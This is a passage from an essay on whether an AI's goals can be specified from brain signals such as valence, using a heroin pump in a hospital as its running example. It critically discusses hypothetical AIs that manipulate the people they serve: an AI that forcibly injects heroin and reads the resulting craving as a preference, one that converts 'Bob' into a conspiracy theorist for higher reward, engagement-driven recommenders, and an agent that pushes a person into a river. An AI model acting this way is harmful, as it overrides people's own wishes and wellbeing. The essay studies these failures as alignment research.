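|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday evening | 5 / 3 ≈ 1.7 | 8 / 4 = 2 | The visit |
| Friday evening | 5 / 1 = 5 | 8 / 2 = 4 | The dose |

The patient can sincerely ask the AI to lock the pump on Wednesday and to unlock it on Friday. The formula predicts both requests but does not determine which one the AI should obey. Most people would side with the Wednesday request, partly because being close to a dose seems a poor reason to value it more. That is a normative assumption, but a fairly modest one, because it relies on one of the patient's own requests.

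### Parfit's daily injection

An AI might try to settle such conflicts by satisfying as many of the patient's desires as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones. Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) describes a drug that poses a problem for this approach. Someone offers to make you an addict. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have enough of the drug, and your life otherwise goes on as before.

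You would probably decline and, if the person went ahead anyway, regret being an addict. But these wishes may be much weaker than the morning desire. Suppose the desire for the injection has a strength of 10 each day, and the wish to be free of it has a strength of 2. Satisfying the first and frustrating the second gives a daily total of +8. A theory that adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, which Parfit calls "summative", therefore implies that the addiction benefits you.

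Parfit's example is a harder case for a brain-based specification than Redish's model, where the learned value was wrong because the drug had interfered with learning. In Parfit's example, a scanner could measure the strength of every desire correctly, and the total would still favor the injections. Worley's formula could give the same result if it weighted desires by their strength.

Parfit rejects the obvious fix, which is to ignore any desire that the person would rather not have. People in pain would also rather not have their intense desire for the pain to stop, and if the AI ignored that desire, it would have no reason to give them morphine.

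Parfit favors counting only "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and after becoming addicted you would prefer to stop. Each morning's desire for the drug doesn't count separately, because you already took it into account in forming those preferences. The blog post *Global preferences* (2005) similarly proposes weighing a desire by its place in the person's whole set of desires rather than by how strong it feels.

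This is a good answer for the addict who wants to stop. It also keeps the AI from choosing a very long, barely pleasant life over fifty excellent years just because the small pleasures add up to more. But it is hard to apply using brain signals. A scanner might measure how strongly the patient wants the injection, but the AI also has to know that another, weaker desire is about the patient's life as a whole, so it again has to work out what a brain state refers to.

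The answer also depends on whether the addict endorses the addiction. Parfit's addict regrets it, so both the earlier and the later self would prefer a life without it, but the addict who endorses the drug has a global preference for it. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, gives a similar example without an addictive drug. A billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city you find unappealing, with friends and a career you don't want. A pill will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You will then have fewer unsatisfied desires than you would have had at home.

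The new life seems better if each life is judged by the desires the person would have in it, but the old one seems better if both are judged by the desires the person has now. Heathwood defends the first approach but grants that this example may attract people to the second. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that would raise a happy person's well-being by replacing their goals and loved ones. It argues that taking the pill could be worse for someone who wants to honour their present attachments.

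Judging everything by a person's present desires has a problem too. Parfit imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* and being glad of it all evening, although he would have been just as glad to be at a party if he had gone. If we judge by the desires he has in the life he actually leads, whichever evening he spends counts as better than the other. Parfit instead compares how strong the preferences would be in each alternative. That works for a quiet evening, but it could favour the drug if the addict endorses it more strongly than the sober person rejects it. An AI that controls the pump could also strengthen the addict's endorsement.

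### People as the product of learning

A commenter on *Values, Valence, and Alignment* used heroin to argue that people are not valence maximisers, even if their brains learn from a single valence signal. The learning leads people to value particular things. Someone who grew up with family meals and friends learned to value them because they raised the signal. That person may still refuse heroin, although it would raise the signal more. The commenter considered this refusal a fully valid human preference, not a failure to maximise valence.

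The commenter compared this with evolution. In the environment where humans evolved, people behaved as if they wanted nourishing food and reproduction. Today they behave as if they want tasty food and sex, and if they had a button that pumped heroin into their brains, they might behave as if they wanted heroin. What people seem to aim for depends on what is available. Similarly, the preferences that the valence signal produces depend on what a person grows up with, so people who grew up on "super-heroin" would probably want only super-heroin.

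This argument is convincing against a formula that scores the heroin outcome by the valence it would produce. The patient's brain learned from the life the patient actually led, which doesn't guarantee that the patient will want whatever would maximize the signal. The argument is weaker against an AI that measures the patient's present valence for the thought "I am a heroin addict". If that valence is strongly negative, as it may be, the AI would detect the patient's refusal in the brain.

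The commenter concluded that the AI would have to use behaviour to learn preferences such as refusing heroin. Worley replied that a good model of the brain permits smaller assumptions, but this doesn't address the point about maximising valence. A detailed scan might show both the refusal and how high the signal would go after a dose, but the engineer would still have to decide which of them the AI should follow.

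If the refusal is valid because it came out of the person's own learning, as the commenter argues, then the preference of someone who grew up on super-heroin seems valid too. An AI that looks after an adult can respect whatever that adult has learned to want, but one that looks after a baby has to help choose the environment the baby learns in, and it can't base that choice on preferences the baby doesn't have yet.

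### An injection by force

The AI may also change an adult's preferences and then treat the new ones as evidence of what the person wanted. Armstrong's *Heroin model* shows how an AI that regards a person's preferences as fixed facts could do this. The AI either forcibly injects someone with heroin or leaves them alone. It then observes whether they seek heroin strongly or mildly, avoid it strongly or mildly, or are indifferent.

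The AI starts with the sensible belief that the person probably dislikes heroin, giving a 45% probability to a strong dislike and 45% to a mild one, so it leaves them alone. But it also considers conditional preferences, such as "likes heroin if someone has forced it on them, and dislikes it otherwise". With five possible attitudes in each of the two situations, there are 25 combinations.

The AI then learns that people desperately seek more heroin after a forced injection, but mildly avoid it if the AI leaves them alone. Because the AI assumes that people always act rationally on their preferences, it can only conclude that they strongly like heroin after a forced injection and mildly dislike it without one. The AI scores the two actions as follows.

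| Action | Preference that then applies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inject | Strongly likes heroin, and gets it | 2 |
| Leave alone | Mildly dislikes heroin, and avoids it | 1 |

The AI therefore injects the person with heroin. It predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, and learning to do so led it to the wrong decision. The correct assumption is that the injection overwrites the person's preferences, so nothing they do afterwards is evidence of what they wanted before. The AI can't discover this by observing the person, because every possible behaviour is rational given a sufficiently elaborate preference. Armstrong adds that the AI could then offer the addict more heroin for saying that whatever goal the AI chose was their own.

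In the discussion's most serious objection, a commenter pointed out that subtracting 1,000 from the score of every outcome after a forced injection would not change the predicted behaviour. The addict would still seek heroin just as hard, but injecting would now score −998, so the AI would leave the person alone. Someone may also seek a drug desperately to escape the misery of being without it, not because having it is wonderful. Armstrong agreed that different preferences need a common scale before they can be compared. The example therefore shows that an AI of this kind could choose the injection, but not that it would under every reasonable scale.

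Other critics doubted that anyone would build such an AI. One imagined an AI that assigns a 40% probability to the person liking heroin, and values an injection at +5 if they do and −5 if they don't. Before any injection, the average value is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the AI does not inject. It also expects people to be right about their likes 80% of the time, so it wrongly predicts that most people would still say they disliked heroin after an injection. It behaves well because its model of heroin's effects is wrong. Armstrong worries about what happens when such an AI corrects its predictions but still assumes that people act rationally.

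Brain recordings could help by showing that the injection changed the brain's learning system directly, whereas a conversation about a drug's benefits would have worked through what the patient knows and believes. That would be a good reason to distrust what the patient does afterwards. But effective treatments for depression also change brains directly, and people often welcome the result, so the AI would still need a rule for deciding which changes to distrust.

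### Serving preferences that the AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extended the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning by making the person's reward function *R*_θ depend on their cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change both the outside world and θ.

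In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state Bob hates the idea and gives it a reward of −100. But seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives each showing +100. Doing nothing has a reward of 0 and returns him to his natural state. If the AI adds up Bob's own judgement at each moment, two steps of conspiracy theories total zero. Three total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. The forced injection is the same case with heroin in place of conspiracy theories.

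Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. The table applies them to a patient who starts out sober and has Bob's numbers.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What the AI does | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The patient at each moment | Injects, if it plans far enough ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The patient at the end | Injects at once | Ignores everything the patient wanted before |
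| Initial | The patient at the start | Leaves the patient alone | Would keep an addict addicted |
| Natural shifts | The patient as they would have become without the AI | Leaves the patient alone | Can't aim for better preferences than those |
| Constrained real-time | The patient at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves the patient alone | May forbid most kinds of help |
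| Myopic | The patient now, one step at a time | Leaves the patient alone | Can't plan, and misses slow harm |
| Privileged | One self that somebody picks | Depends on which self | Somebody has to pick |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every self the patient could become | Leaves the patient alone | May allow the AI to do nothing at all |

Several rules handle heroin well but give bad results in other cases. The initial rule, which follows the wishes a person starts with, seems the natural way to protect someone who refuses the drug. But if someone starts therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought, the rule would lead a chatbot to encourage those patterns. It can even lead an AI to turn a person into someone who hates the result. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial wishes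 makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though by his new standards the life is worth −10 at every step.

The rule of unambiguous improvement, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious. It allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged in state θ. If several policies pass, the AI picks one that no other policy improves on for some selves without making it worse for others. This rule blocks the injection because the sober patient objects. It would also block treatment for an addict if one possible self, such as the addict who endorses the drug, preferred to be left alone.

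Making the AI plan less far ahead is no general solution either. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions, that an AI that follows the real-time rule and plans far enough ahead will always change the person if doing so gives a higher average reward from then on. But an AI that plans only one step ahead can choose clickbait, which pleases users now and loses their trust later. Some current systems already resemble the riskier rules. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time are close to the real-time rule. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is similar to the final rule, because people rate an answer after it may already have influenced them.

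The examples are deliberately simple, and the paper tests no real people. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. The most important result for brain-based specifications is that the rules can fail even though Carroll and colleagues assume the AI already knows every reward function the person could have and how its actions would change them. A perfect brain scanner could provide no more than that, and someone would still have to decide which self the AI should serve.

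We can't make that decision from the numbers alone. A patient might hate the first session of physiotherapy (−100) and then come to love it (+100), exactly as in Bob's case, and most people would want the AI to persist. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by noting that they could rewrite Bob's story so that the influence seems desirable without changing the mathematics. They suggest that letting people express preferences about being changed may help, though their model can represent such preferences only indirectly. This would suit the patient who refuses heroin mainly because they don't want to become someone who craves it.

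It would do less for the person who grew up on the drug, who may not want to stop craving it. Under the rule of unambiguous improvement, the objections of a drug-free version of this person count only if the AI could bring that version about. If it could, the AI may neither supply the drug nor wean the person off it, because the drug-free self would object to the first and the current self to the second. If withdrawal would kill the person, the AI can't bring about a drug-free version, so the rule allows it to keep the pump running.

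## Whether normal conditions can be described without appeal to values

Heroin looks like an easy exception to write into the AI's instructions. An engineer could tell the AI to trust the patient's signal under normal conditions, the circumstances in which it is a trustworthy guide to what the patient wants, and to ignore it the rest of the time. The 2019 commenter expected this to fail because the description of normal conditions would itself depend on values. In full, the reasoning is:

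1. The AI should count the signal only under normal conditions.
2. Normal conditions must exclude heroin but include painkillers, antidepressants, falling in love and persuasion by good reasons.
3. No property that the AI could detect without a judgement about values separates heroin from the rest.
4. The AI's model of normal conditions is therefore value-laden.

Some people would draw up a different list. Someone who distrusts antidepressants might group them with heroin. That disagreement would be about what is good for people, so it supports the argument. The claim most open to challenge is that no value-free property can pick out normal conditions, and one way to test it is to try some candidates.

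### What is common and what is ancient

The simplest test is to rely on the signal only in circumstances that people commonly meet. An AI could apply this test just by counting, since few people ever inject heroin, while most fall in love or change their minds at some point. But opioids are rare in most homes and common on a surgical ward, so somebody first has to decide whose circumstances to count.

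How common something is also doesn't show whether it is good for people. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, report that more than 57 million Americans smoked during a single month of 1999, and that 70% of smokers in 2000 wanted to quit completely. They also note that clinicians used to class homosexuality as a psychiatric disorder, mainly because it departed from a perceived norm. An AI that relied on what is common might trust a man's signal when he falls in love with a woman but ignore it when he falls in love with a man.

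Evolution gives a better reason to trust the signal in some circumstances and not others. Pleasure in food and company led human ancestors towards things that kept them alive, and they could not inject drugs or stimulate their brains with electrodes. In the comments on *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley agrees that evolution shaped valence. Counting the signal only in circumstances like those in which it evolved would include the pleasure of falling in love but exclude that of heroin.

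Antidepressants fail this test too, because no ancestor had them. An engineer could admit a new medicine if it restores something that evolution selected for, such as sleep or appetite. But contraceptives prevent something that evolution selected for, and people take them for that reason. Ancestral life also surely included the satisfaction of humiliating a rival, which a good nurse would not arrange for a patient.

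### How the change came about

The AI could instead judge a change in the signal by its cause, counting changes that come through the senses and reasoning and ignoring those that bypass them. This fits the intuition that a drug-induced high isn't a response to anything in the patient's life.

But this rule excludes antidepressants and methadone along with heroin. Methadone activates the same receptors as heroin but makes relapse less frequent. The rule also allows lies and propaganda, because they go through the senses, as the forged test results did. To admit arguments and exclude lies, the AI would have to count only changes that come from good reasoning, and somebody would have to say what makes reasoning good.

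Engineers can also use causal routes to remove an AI's incentive to change what people want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) begins with content recommendation systems, which can perform well by making users' tastes more predictable. Specifying which tastes users ought to have would be an unenviable job, so the researchers try to avoid it by treating some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that the AI should not use them as a means to its ends.

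The AI then scores each action as if the delicate parts had developed the way they would have under some default action. Instead of maximising *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), it maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

where *U* is the total reward, *a* is the action, *ā* is the default action and *Z* is the delicate part of the world. Suppose that *Z* is the patient's wishes and that the default is to leave the patient alone. The AI can also inject heroin, or it can explain why some unpleasant exercises help and then provide them.

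| Action | Score by the wishes that the action produces | Score by the wishes the patient would otherwise have had |
|---|---|---|
| Inject heroin | 10 | −5 |
| Explain the exercises and provide them | 6 | 1 |
| Leave the patient alone | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary AI injects the heroin. An AI with a path-specific objective does much better by leaving the patient alone, but it also doesn't offer the explanation, because its objective doesn't reward persuading anyone. To keep the explanation, an engineer has to treat wishes that change through explanations as ordinary and wishes that change through drugs as delicate, which is the distinction the engineer was trying to draw in the first place.

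The definition of "delicate" also refers to what is good and bad. Farquhar and colleagues call something delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to make worse through deliberate influence. For the method to be safe, the delicate part must also be "stable", meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to be bad. In their simulated recommender, they treated users' tastes as delicate but let the program build loyalty, assuming that winning loyalty through good service is fine. That assumption seems reasonable for a news site, but some people would object to a hospital AI that made patients loyal to it.

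In the simulation, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted somewhat even when the program chose articles at random, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. The researchers could not score the resulting tastes as better or worse because they did not know which changes would be desirable.

In a simpler experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10, while an agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if a random action makes the second agent push the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. In the hospital, though, an AI that had made the patient an addict by mistake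 might take the addict's wishes as its new starting point and keep the pump running.

### Neuroscience and mistaken choices

The economists Bernheim and Rangel offer the best case for drawing the line scientifically. They argue that the brain has a simple mechanism for forecasting how much pleasure an action will bring. It normally learns from the pleasure that follows, but addictive drugs also act on it directly, regardless of how much pleasure the person gets. As a result, things associated with the drug come to trigger a hugely exaggerated forecast. The person may then take the drug because part of the brain is in effect using false information.

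They compare this to American visitors in London who step in front of traffic because they looked only to the left, although they know it comes from the right. Nobody infers that these visitors want to be hit.

The two economists treat only some drug use as a mistake. In their model, a person in a "cold" state chooses what they most prefer, which may be the drug. A person in a "hot" state takes the drug whether they prefer it or not. Past use and the cues a person meets make the hot state more likely. For a drug like heroin, they assume the weekly chance of unwanted use rises as high as 80%, compared with 25% for cigarettes. An AI could follow this model by counting what the patient wants in the cold state and ignoring what the patient does in the hot one. The economists conclude that addiction belongs with psychoses and eating disorders, not with musical taste, and say they base this on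 scientific evidence "rather than subjective normative standards".

Bernheim and Rangel's theory is less settled than it looked in 2005, because it resembles Redish's model of addiction and the same conflicting evidence from rats applies to both. But even if they are right about the brain, they need an assumption about what the forecasting mechanism ought to do. An antidepressant might act directly on this mechanism in a patient who expects no pleasure from anything, and make the forecasts more accurate. It would interfere with the mechanism as heroin does, yet most people would call it a cure. So heroin's effect is a malfunction because it makes the forecasts inaccurate. The normative assumption is that forecasts should match later pleasure, and that choices based on inaccurate forecasts don't show what someone really wants.

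This assumption is modest, and a test based on it does well. If the AI ignores only wishes that come from a drug's direct effect and rest on inaccurate forecasts, it ignores the wish for heroin and counts the wish for the antidepressant. It also counts wishes that come from falling in love, because even if people in love expect too much happiness, no drug caused the error. The test fails for a drug that gives enormous pleasure and leaves forecasts accurate, because a patient can refuse such a drug without being mistaken about how pleasant it would be.

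Bernheim and Rangel also need evidence from behaviour. They know of no objective way to count mistakes from choices alone, because someone can always insist that people prefer whatever they choose. They suggest comparing intentions with later actions, for example by measuring how many smokers relapse within a week of deciding to quit for good. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), their later work proposes discarding choices made when people could not take in or process information properly, and relying on the rest. Neuroscience then helps to identify which choices to trust, but people's values are still inferred from those choices. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim no longer agrees with all of this earlier work.

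### Consent beforehand and approval afterwards

Alternatively, the AI could count the signal only if the patient had agreed in advance to whatever raised it. This would rule out a forced injection but allow painkillers and antidepressants the patient asked for. It could also protect people from their own addictions. Some addicts admit themselves to locked clinics because they expect to crave the drug and want someone to stop them.

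But people don't usually arrange to fall in love, and some fall in love after resolving not to. No one can agree in advance to be convinced by an argument they haven't heard. Requiring consent may also fail to exclude heroin, since a curious person may agree to a first dose. Consent can mislead even when it looks sensible. According to Bernheim and Rangel, some experienced users enter detox to make the next high more intense.

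An engineer might therefore require that the patient be informed, free from pressure and competent to decide. These requirements specify which decisions deserve respect, and a scanner could not supply them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that turning eighteen matters a great deal in law but doesn't change how a person's brain makes decisions. It is hard to say objectively why a reckless nineteen-year-old's choices should count when a fourteen-year-old's don't.

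Asking whether people approve of a change afterwards works better for love and persuasion, because people are often glad of changes they didn't plan. This test also counts against much drug use, because addicts often describe past use as a mistake that left them worse off even at the time, and some think so while taking the drug.

The main weakness of relying on approval is that an addict may endorse the drug, as may someone who grew up on it and has never wanted anything else. Approval can also be missing when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the nurse gives the patient good evidence that an old friend has been stealing from the patient. The patient may wish they had never found out, even though good reasons changed their mind. The engineer could ignore approval produced by a drug and regret caused by hearing the truth, but would then need another way to tell good influences from bad ones,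 which is what approval was meant to provide.

### What the patient would want on reflection

Informed reflection is the test that handles the examples best. The AI counts the signal if the patient, knowing the facts and thinking clearly, would endorse what raised it. Most people who understood addiction would reject heroin but accept painkillers and persuasion by good reasons. The test also allows for the patient's mistakes, so the AI does not have to obey every passing wish.

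When people's choices are inconsistent, economists often use a similar idea and try to work out what those people would have chosen without limits on their attention, information, reasoning or self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification" and object that it assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In one experiment they discuss, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, but students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. It seems irrational for the value to depend on how the question is asked, but that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

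Even perfect reasoning may not reveal what a person "really" wants. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He is otherwise just like Joe, who is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner knows everything ever published about cake, but he may still want cake more when he sees it first. If so, his choice involves no error of reasoning.

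*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality from structural rationality, which is roughly how well a person's attitudes fit together. This lets economists describe purified preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. But a student could be consistent by always valuing a mug at $3 or always at $7, so consistency alone would not determine which value is the student's purified preference.

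The objection has limits, because some choices are clearly mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more for exactly the same electricity has probably made one. Taking heroin may be almost as clearly a mistake for most people. It is less clear whether the patient should accept a medicine that makes them calmer but less ambitious. The patient might reasonably accept it after hearing about the calm and refuse it after hearing about the lost ambition. The AI would have to decide how to present the choice, and its main evidence about the patient's considered view would be the patient's answer.

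### Concepts that describe and evaluate

The failure of these seven tests does not prove that every test must fail. In principle, a long enough list of chemicals, doses and situations could draw the line in purely physical terms. But someone would need value judgements to write the list, and it would not cover drugs that have not been invented yet. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that people need value judgements to find the line than as a claim that no physical description of it exists.

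Words such as "cruel" have the same problem. Calling a nurse cruel both describes and criticises what the nurse did. Philosophers call such concepts "thick". An engineer who tried to separate the description from the criticism by defining cruelty as knowingly causing pain would count a dentist as cruel and leave out a nurse who cheerfully ignores a lonely patient. To improve the definition, the engineer has to keep asking which cases are wrong in the way that cruelty is wrong.

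Many of the words that could define normal conditions are also thick, including "healthy", "manipulated" and "coerced". Even "addiction" is thick, because the clinical definition that Bernheim and Rangel use includes "unwanted" use despite "harmful" consequences. An AI that applies this definition has to know what the patient wants and what harms them.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam rejected a strict dichotomy between facts and values. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, quotes Putnam's complaint that people misheard this as "there is no difference between facts and values". Winsberg similarly argues that facts and values in scientific advice are different in concept but nearly impossible to separate in practice. If someone asks whether they can cross the road before a truck arrives, an adviser who answers yes or no has to estimate when the truck will come and weigh how bad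 it would be to get hit.

So values may affect the AI's conclusions even when its definition of normal conditions is purely factual. Suppose it is 80% sure that a new medicine, rather than the patient's own thinking, caused a patient to change their mind. Whether 80% is enough to ignore the patient's request depends on how harmful it would be to overrule a sincere wish, and how harmful to obey one caused by the medicine. An engineer could ask the AI to report only the probability, but an AI that acts has to use a threshold. Winsberg also doubts that the probability itself would be free of values, because scientists make value judgements when they choose their models and evidence.

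### How reward shapes the way an agent divides the world

Values can also affect which possibilities an agent distinguishes at all. The philosopher Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that this happens in human minds. Nobody can plan with every detail of the world in view, so people group situations and actions into rough categories. Aronowitz uses a measure of how good such a grouping, *c*, is for planning:

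VOR(*c*) = *U*(π_*c*) − *C*(*c*)

VOR stands for "value of representation". *U*(π_*c*) is the quality of the best plan made with the grouping, and *C*(*c*) is the mental effort or computing power the grouping takes.

Suppose a robot delivers medicines at night. It can use a plain map of the floor, which takes 1 point off its score, or a map that also marks sleeping patients, which takes off 3. If only speed matters, both maps lead to a plan worth 10 points, so the plain map is better (9 to 7). If quiet matters too, the detailed map still leads to a plan worth 10, but the best plan from the plain map is worth only 5, so the detailed map is better (7 to 4). The robot's reward therefore determines whether it distinguishes sleeping patients from waking ones, and someone who saw only the map it used could guess what its designers cared about.

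Aronowitz points out that human categories also have sources other than current rewards. An AI that knew people's rewards might therefore still need to study their categories. For example, French speakers are more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when someone in a video changes direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Categories can also outlast the values that produced them. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. Her feelings and stated beliefs are secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?"

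A scanner that measured only Masha's reward signal might detect no interest on her part in keeping the two apart. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, because the way she divides her options is part of what she values and not just a trace of what she used to value. In another example, Hamza always chooses the option he thinks best for birds. But when he buys windows, he compares single and double panes and never considers the coatings that matter more to birds. Aronowitz thinks that if he regularly overlooked such things, part of him would not care about birds.

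That seems too strong as a general rule. Masha may just have an old habit, and Hamza may love birds but be bad at shopping. Aronowitz is also unsure whether people would find one of the theory's other conclusions intuitive. But people's categories do affect their choices and contain information about their values that the reward signal lacks, and even this weaker claim is a problem for a brain-based specification. A patient who asks whether each treatment will burden their daughter may choose differently from one who asks whether it will hurt, even if both feel the same way about burdens and pain.

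The argument applies to agents with limited time and memory. A powerful AI might need fewer shortcuts than a person, but the people it serves would still rely on theirs. The AI's designers would also have to decide which distinctions it should preserve.

### How much smaller the assumptions become

Even if brain data cannot replace value judgements, Worley expects the data to make the normative assumptions "smaller". In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley accepts that using brain data is still, in a sense, studying behaviour, but in so much more detail that researchers would make fewer mistakes from large leaps of inference.

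| Question about the patient | What brain data might show | What someone still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient enjoy the drug or only crave it? | Wanting is high and liking is low | Liking is the better guide |
| Did the patient understand the warning? | The patient never took it in | An informed choice should count for more |
| Why did the patient change their mind? | A medicine altered how the brain learns | Whether the change is a cure or damage |

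The first two assumptions are short, and most people would accept them in ordinary cases. They are much safer than assuming that whatever the patient does is what the patient wants. Worley is right that this is progress. The third row is harder because we can learn from the brain data what caused the change, but not whether to welcome the change.

Even a small assumption can be dangerous. An AI that assumes a high reward signal is good, for example, could switch on an electrode that produces one. Adding an exception for heroin makes the specification safer but reintroduces value judgements about health, consent and good reasons. An AI would learn most of those judgements from what people say and do.

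The commenter therefore seems right that the specification loses its purity. Whether that is a serious loss depends on why anyone wanted purity. In the 2019 exchange, Worley's reason was safety. Worley argued that without a precise account of values, people could check a method only by watching how the resulting AI behaves, and an AI can behave well for a long time before it does something terrible. That is a good reason to want a theory that people can examine in advance. But a theory is easier to examine when its value judgements are written down than when they are left implicit in the word "normal", so it can give up purity and still be precise.

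### Opinions about identity and population

People have some opinions that are not much like tastes, such as views on what they ought to want, on whether someone who has changed completely is still the same person, and on questions in population ethics, such as whether a future with more happy people is better. The 2019 commenter worried that grounding values in the brain would give these opinions a different basis from a taste for good food, and that the two might then not fit together.

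Worley's reply that brains compute everything people care about doesn't settle how the AI should use these opinions. Suppose the patient believes that creating extra happy people does not make the world better. In Worley's formula, this belief can count only through the valence it produces, perhaps −2 for the thought of a crowded future. If the thought of all that happiness also produces +3, the total is +1 in favour of the crowded future. But the patient objects to adding up happiness in this way at all, and the formula treats that objection as another number to add.

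Learning from behaviour does not automatically solve this. Few people ever do anything that reveals their views on population ethics, so the AI would depend on what they say, and it could make the same mistake by treating a considered principle as one more preference. Still, people can explain that they mean something as a principle, which a valence reading does not record separately.

### Whether values exist at the level of neurons

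In a later discussion of Worley's research agenda, a commenter accepted that the brain plausibly uses valence as a single currency for rating most decisions and predictions, but denied that valence is what people mean by "values". The commenter grouped "values" with "preference", "taste" and "intention", which describe patterns in what a whole person does. On this view, neurons fire but don't choose, and even the idea that someone could have acted differently belongs to descriptions of agents, so calling the brain's inputs to a decision "values" mixes two levels of description.

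Worley answered that a category such as value can show up at several levels. The higher level is meaningful but not enough, because researchers also need to know how neurons produce what people recognise as values. The problem is therefore partly one for neuroscience.

The two also disagreed about how much people need to understand before they build an AI that learns values. The commenter thought that people can't write down the correct structure of human values any more than the full content, so they should aim for a learning process they can trust. Worley did not claim that a complete theory was definitely necessary. But nobody knows how much understanding is enough, and Worley would rather solve a problem that might turn out not to matter than find out too late that it did.

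Worley is probably right that both levels are useful, but the commenter has the better case about which one should define the goal. After a stroke, a patient may recover speech with help from different parts of the brain and still want the same visits from their daughter. An engineer who had defined the patient's values by the activity of particular neurons would have to update the definition, and would probably check the update by asking the patient whether they still wanted to see her.

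## Treating reward as evidence about values

A patient who tells the engineer what they want may be mistaken. People often say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but then I tried it." John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) take such remarks literally in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. The speaker had a belief about their own values, and experience showed that it was false. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward corrects these beliefs by giving the brain evidence about what the person values. On their account, the reward signal is distinct from the values themselves, and it is not a score for how well the person's life is going.

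This suggests using brain signals as evidence about values rather than as the goal. An AI that treats the patient's reward signal as evidence should gain nothing by switching on the electrode, just as a detective who wants to know who broke a window gains nothing by planting fingerprints, because the resulting signal carries no information about what the patient values. But this holds only if the AI correctly attributes the signal to the electrode.

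Wentworth and Lorell claim that reward gives people evidence about their values, as well as shaping their behaviour. A rat that has learned to approach a lever may have no beliefs about what it values. People seem to have such beliefs, and on this account they store them alongside their other beliefs, so learning ordinary facts can change them.

### Ant larvae and wet pavements

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is someone who eats escamoles for the first time. They taste good, so the person concludes that escamoles are worth having. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, imagines eating squirming larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers their estimate of how valuable escamoles are. Next, they hear that escamoles are very healthy. This news produces no reward, but the person already believes that they value health, so they raise their estimate again.

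Later, the person thinks about the disgust. They know they have an inborn aversion to putting insects in their mouth, which would have produced the disgust regardless of what they valued. So they treat the disgust as weak evidence about their values and partly undo the earlier drop.

Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". Lorell illustrates it with a wet pavement, which could be due to rain or to a sprinkler that comes on at random. Someone who learns that the sprinkler was on should think rain less likely than when they first saw the wet pavement.

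The same reasoning works for drugs. Suppose the hospital patient starts watching a quiz show and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that they value it. A rush of pleasure during the show has a probability of 0.8 if they value it and 0.1 if they don't. If they feel a rush, the probability that they value the show becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67.

Now suppose the patient's drip contains a drug that makes a rush 0.95 likely whether or not they value the show. The probability is then

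(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.2,

so the rush changes nothing. The conclusion depends on what the patient believes about the drip.

| What the patient believes | Belief that they value the show after one rush | After a rush on three evenings |
|---|---|---|
| There is no drug in the drip | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| There is an even chance that the drip contains the drug every evening | 0.29 | 0.29 |
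| The drip contains the drug every evening | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The patient feels the same pleasure in each case. If nobody mentions the drug, the patient will be almost certain after three evenings that they love quiz shows, and will say so sincerely. An AI that knows about the drug should doubt this claim, which gives it an advantage over an AI that maximises the signal or one that believes whatever the patient says.

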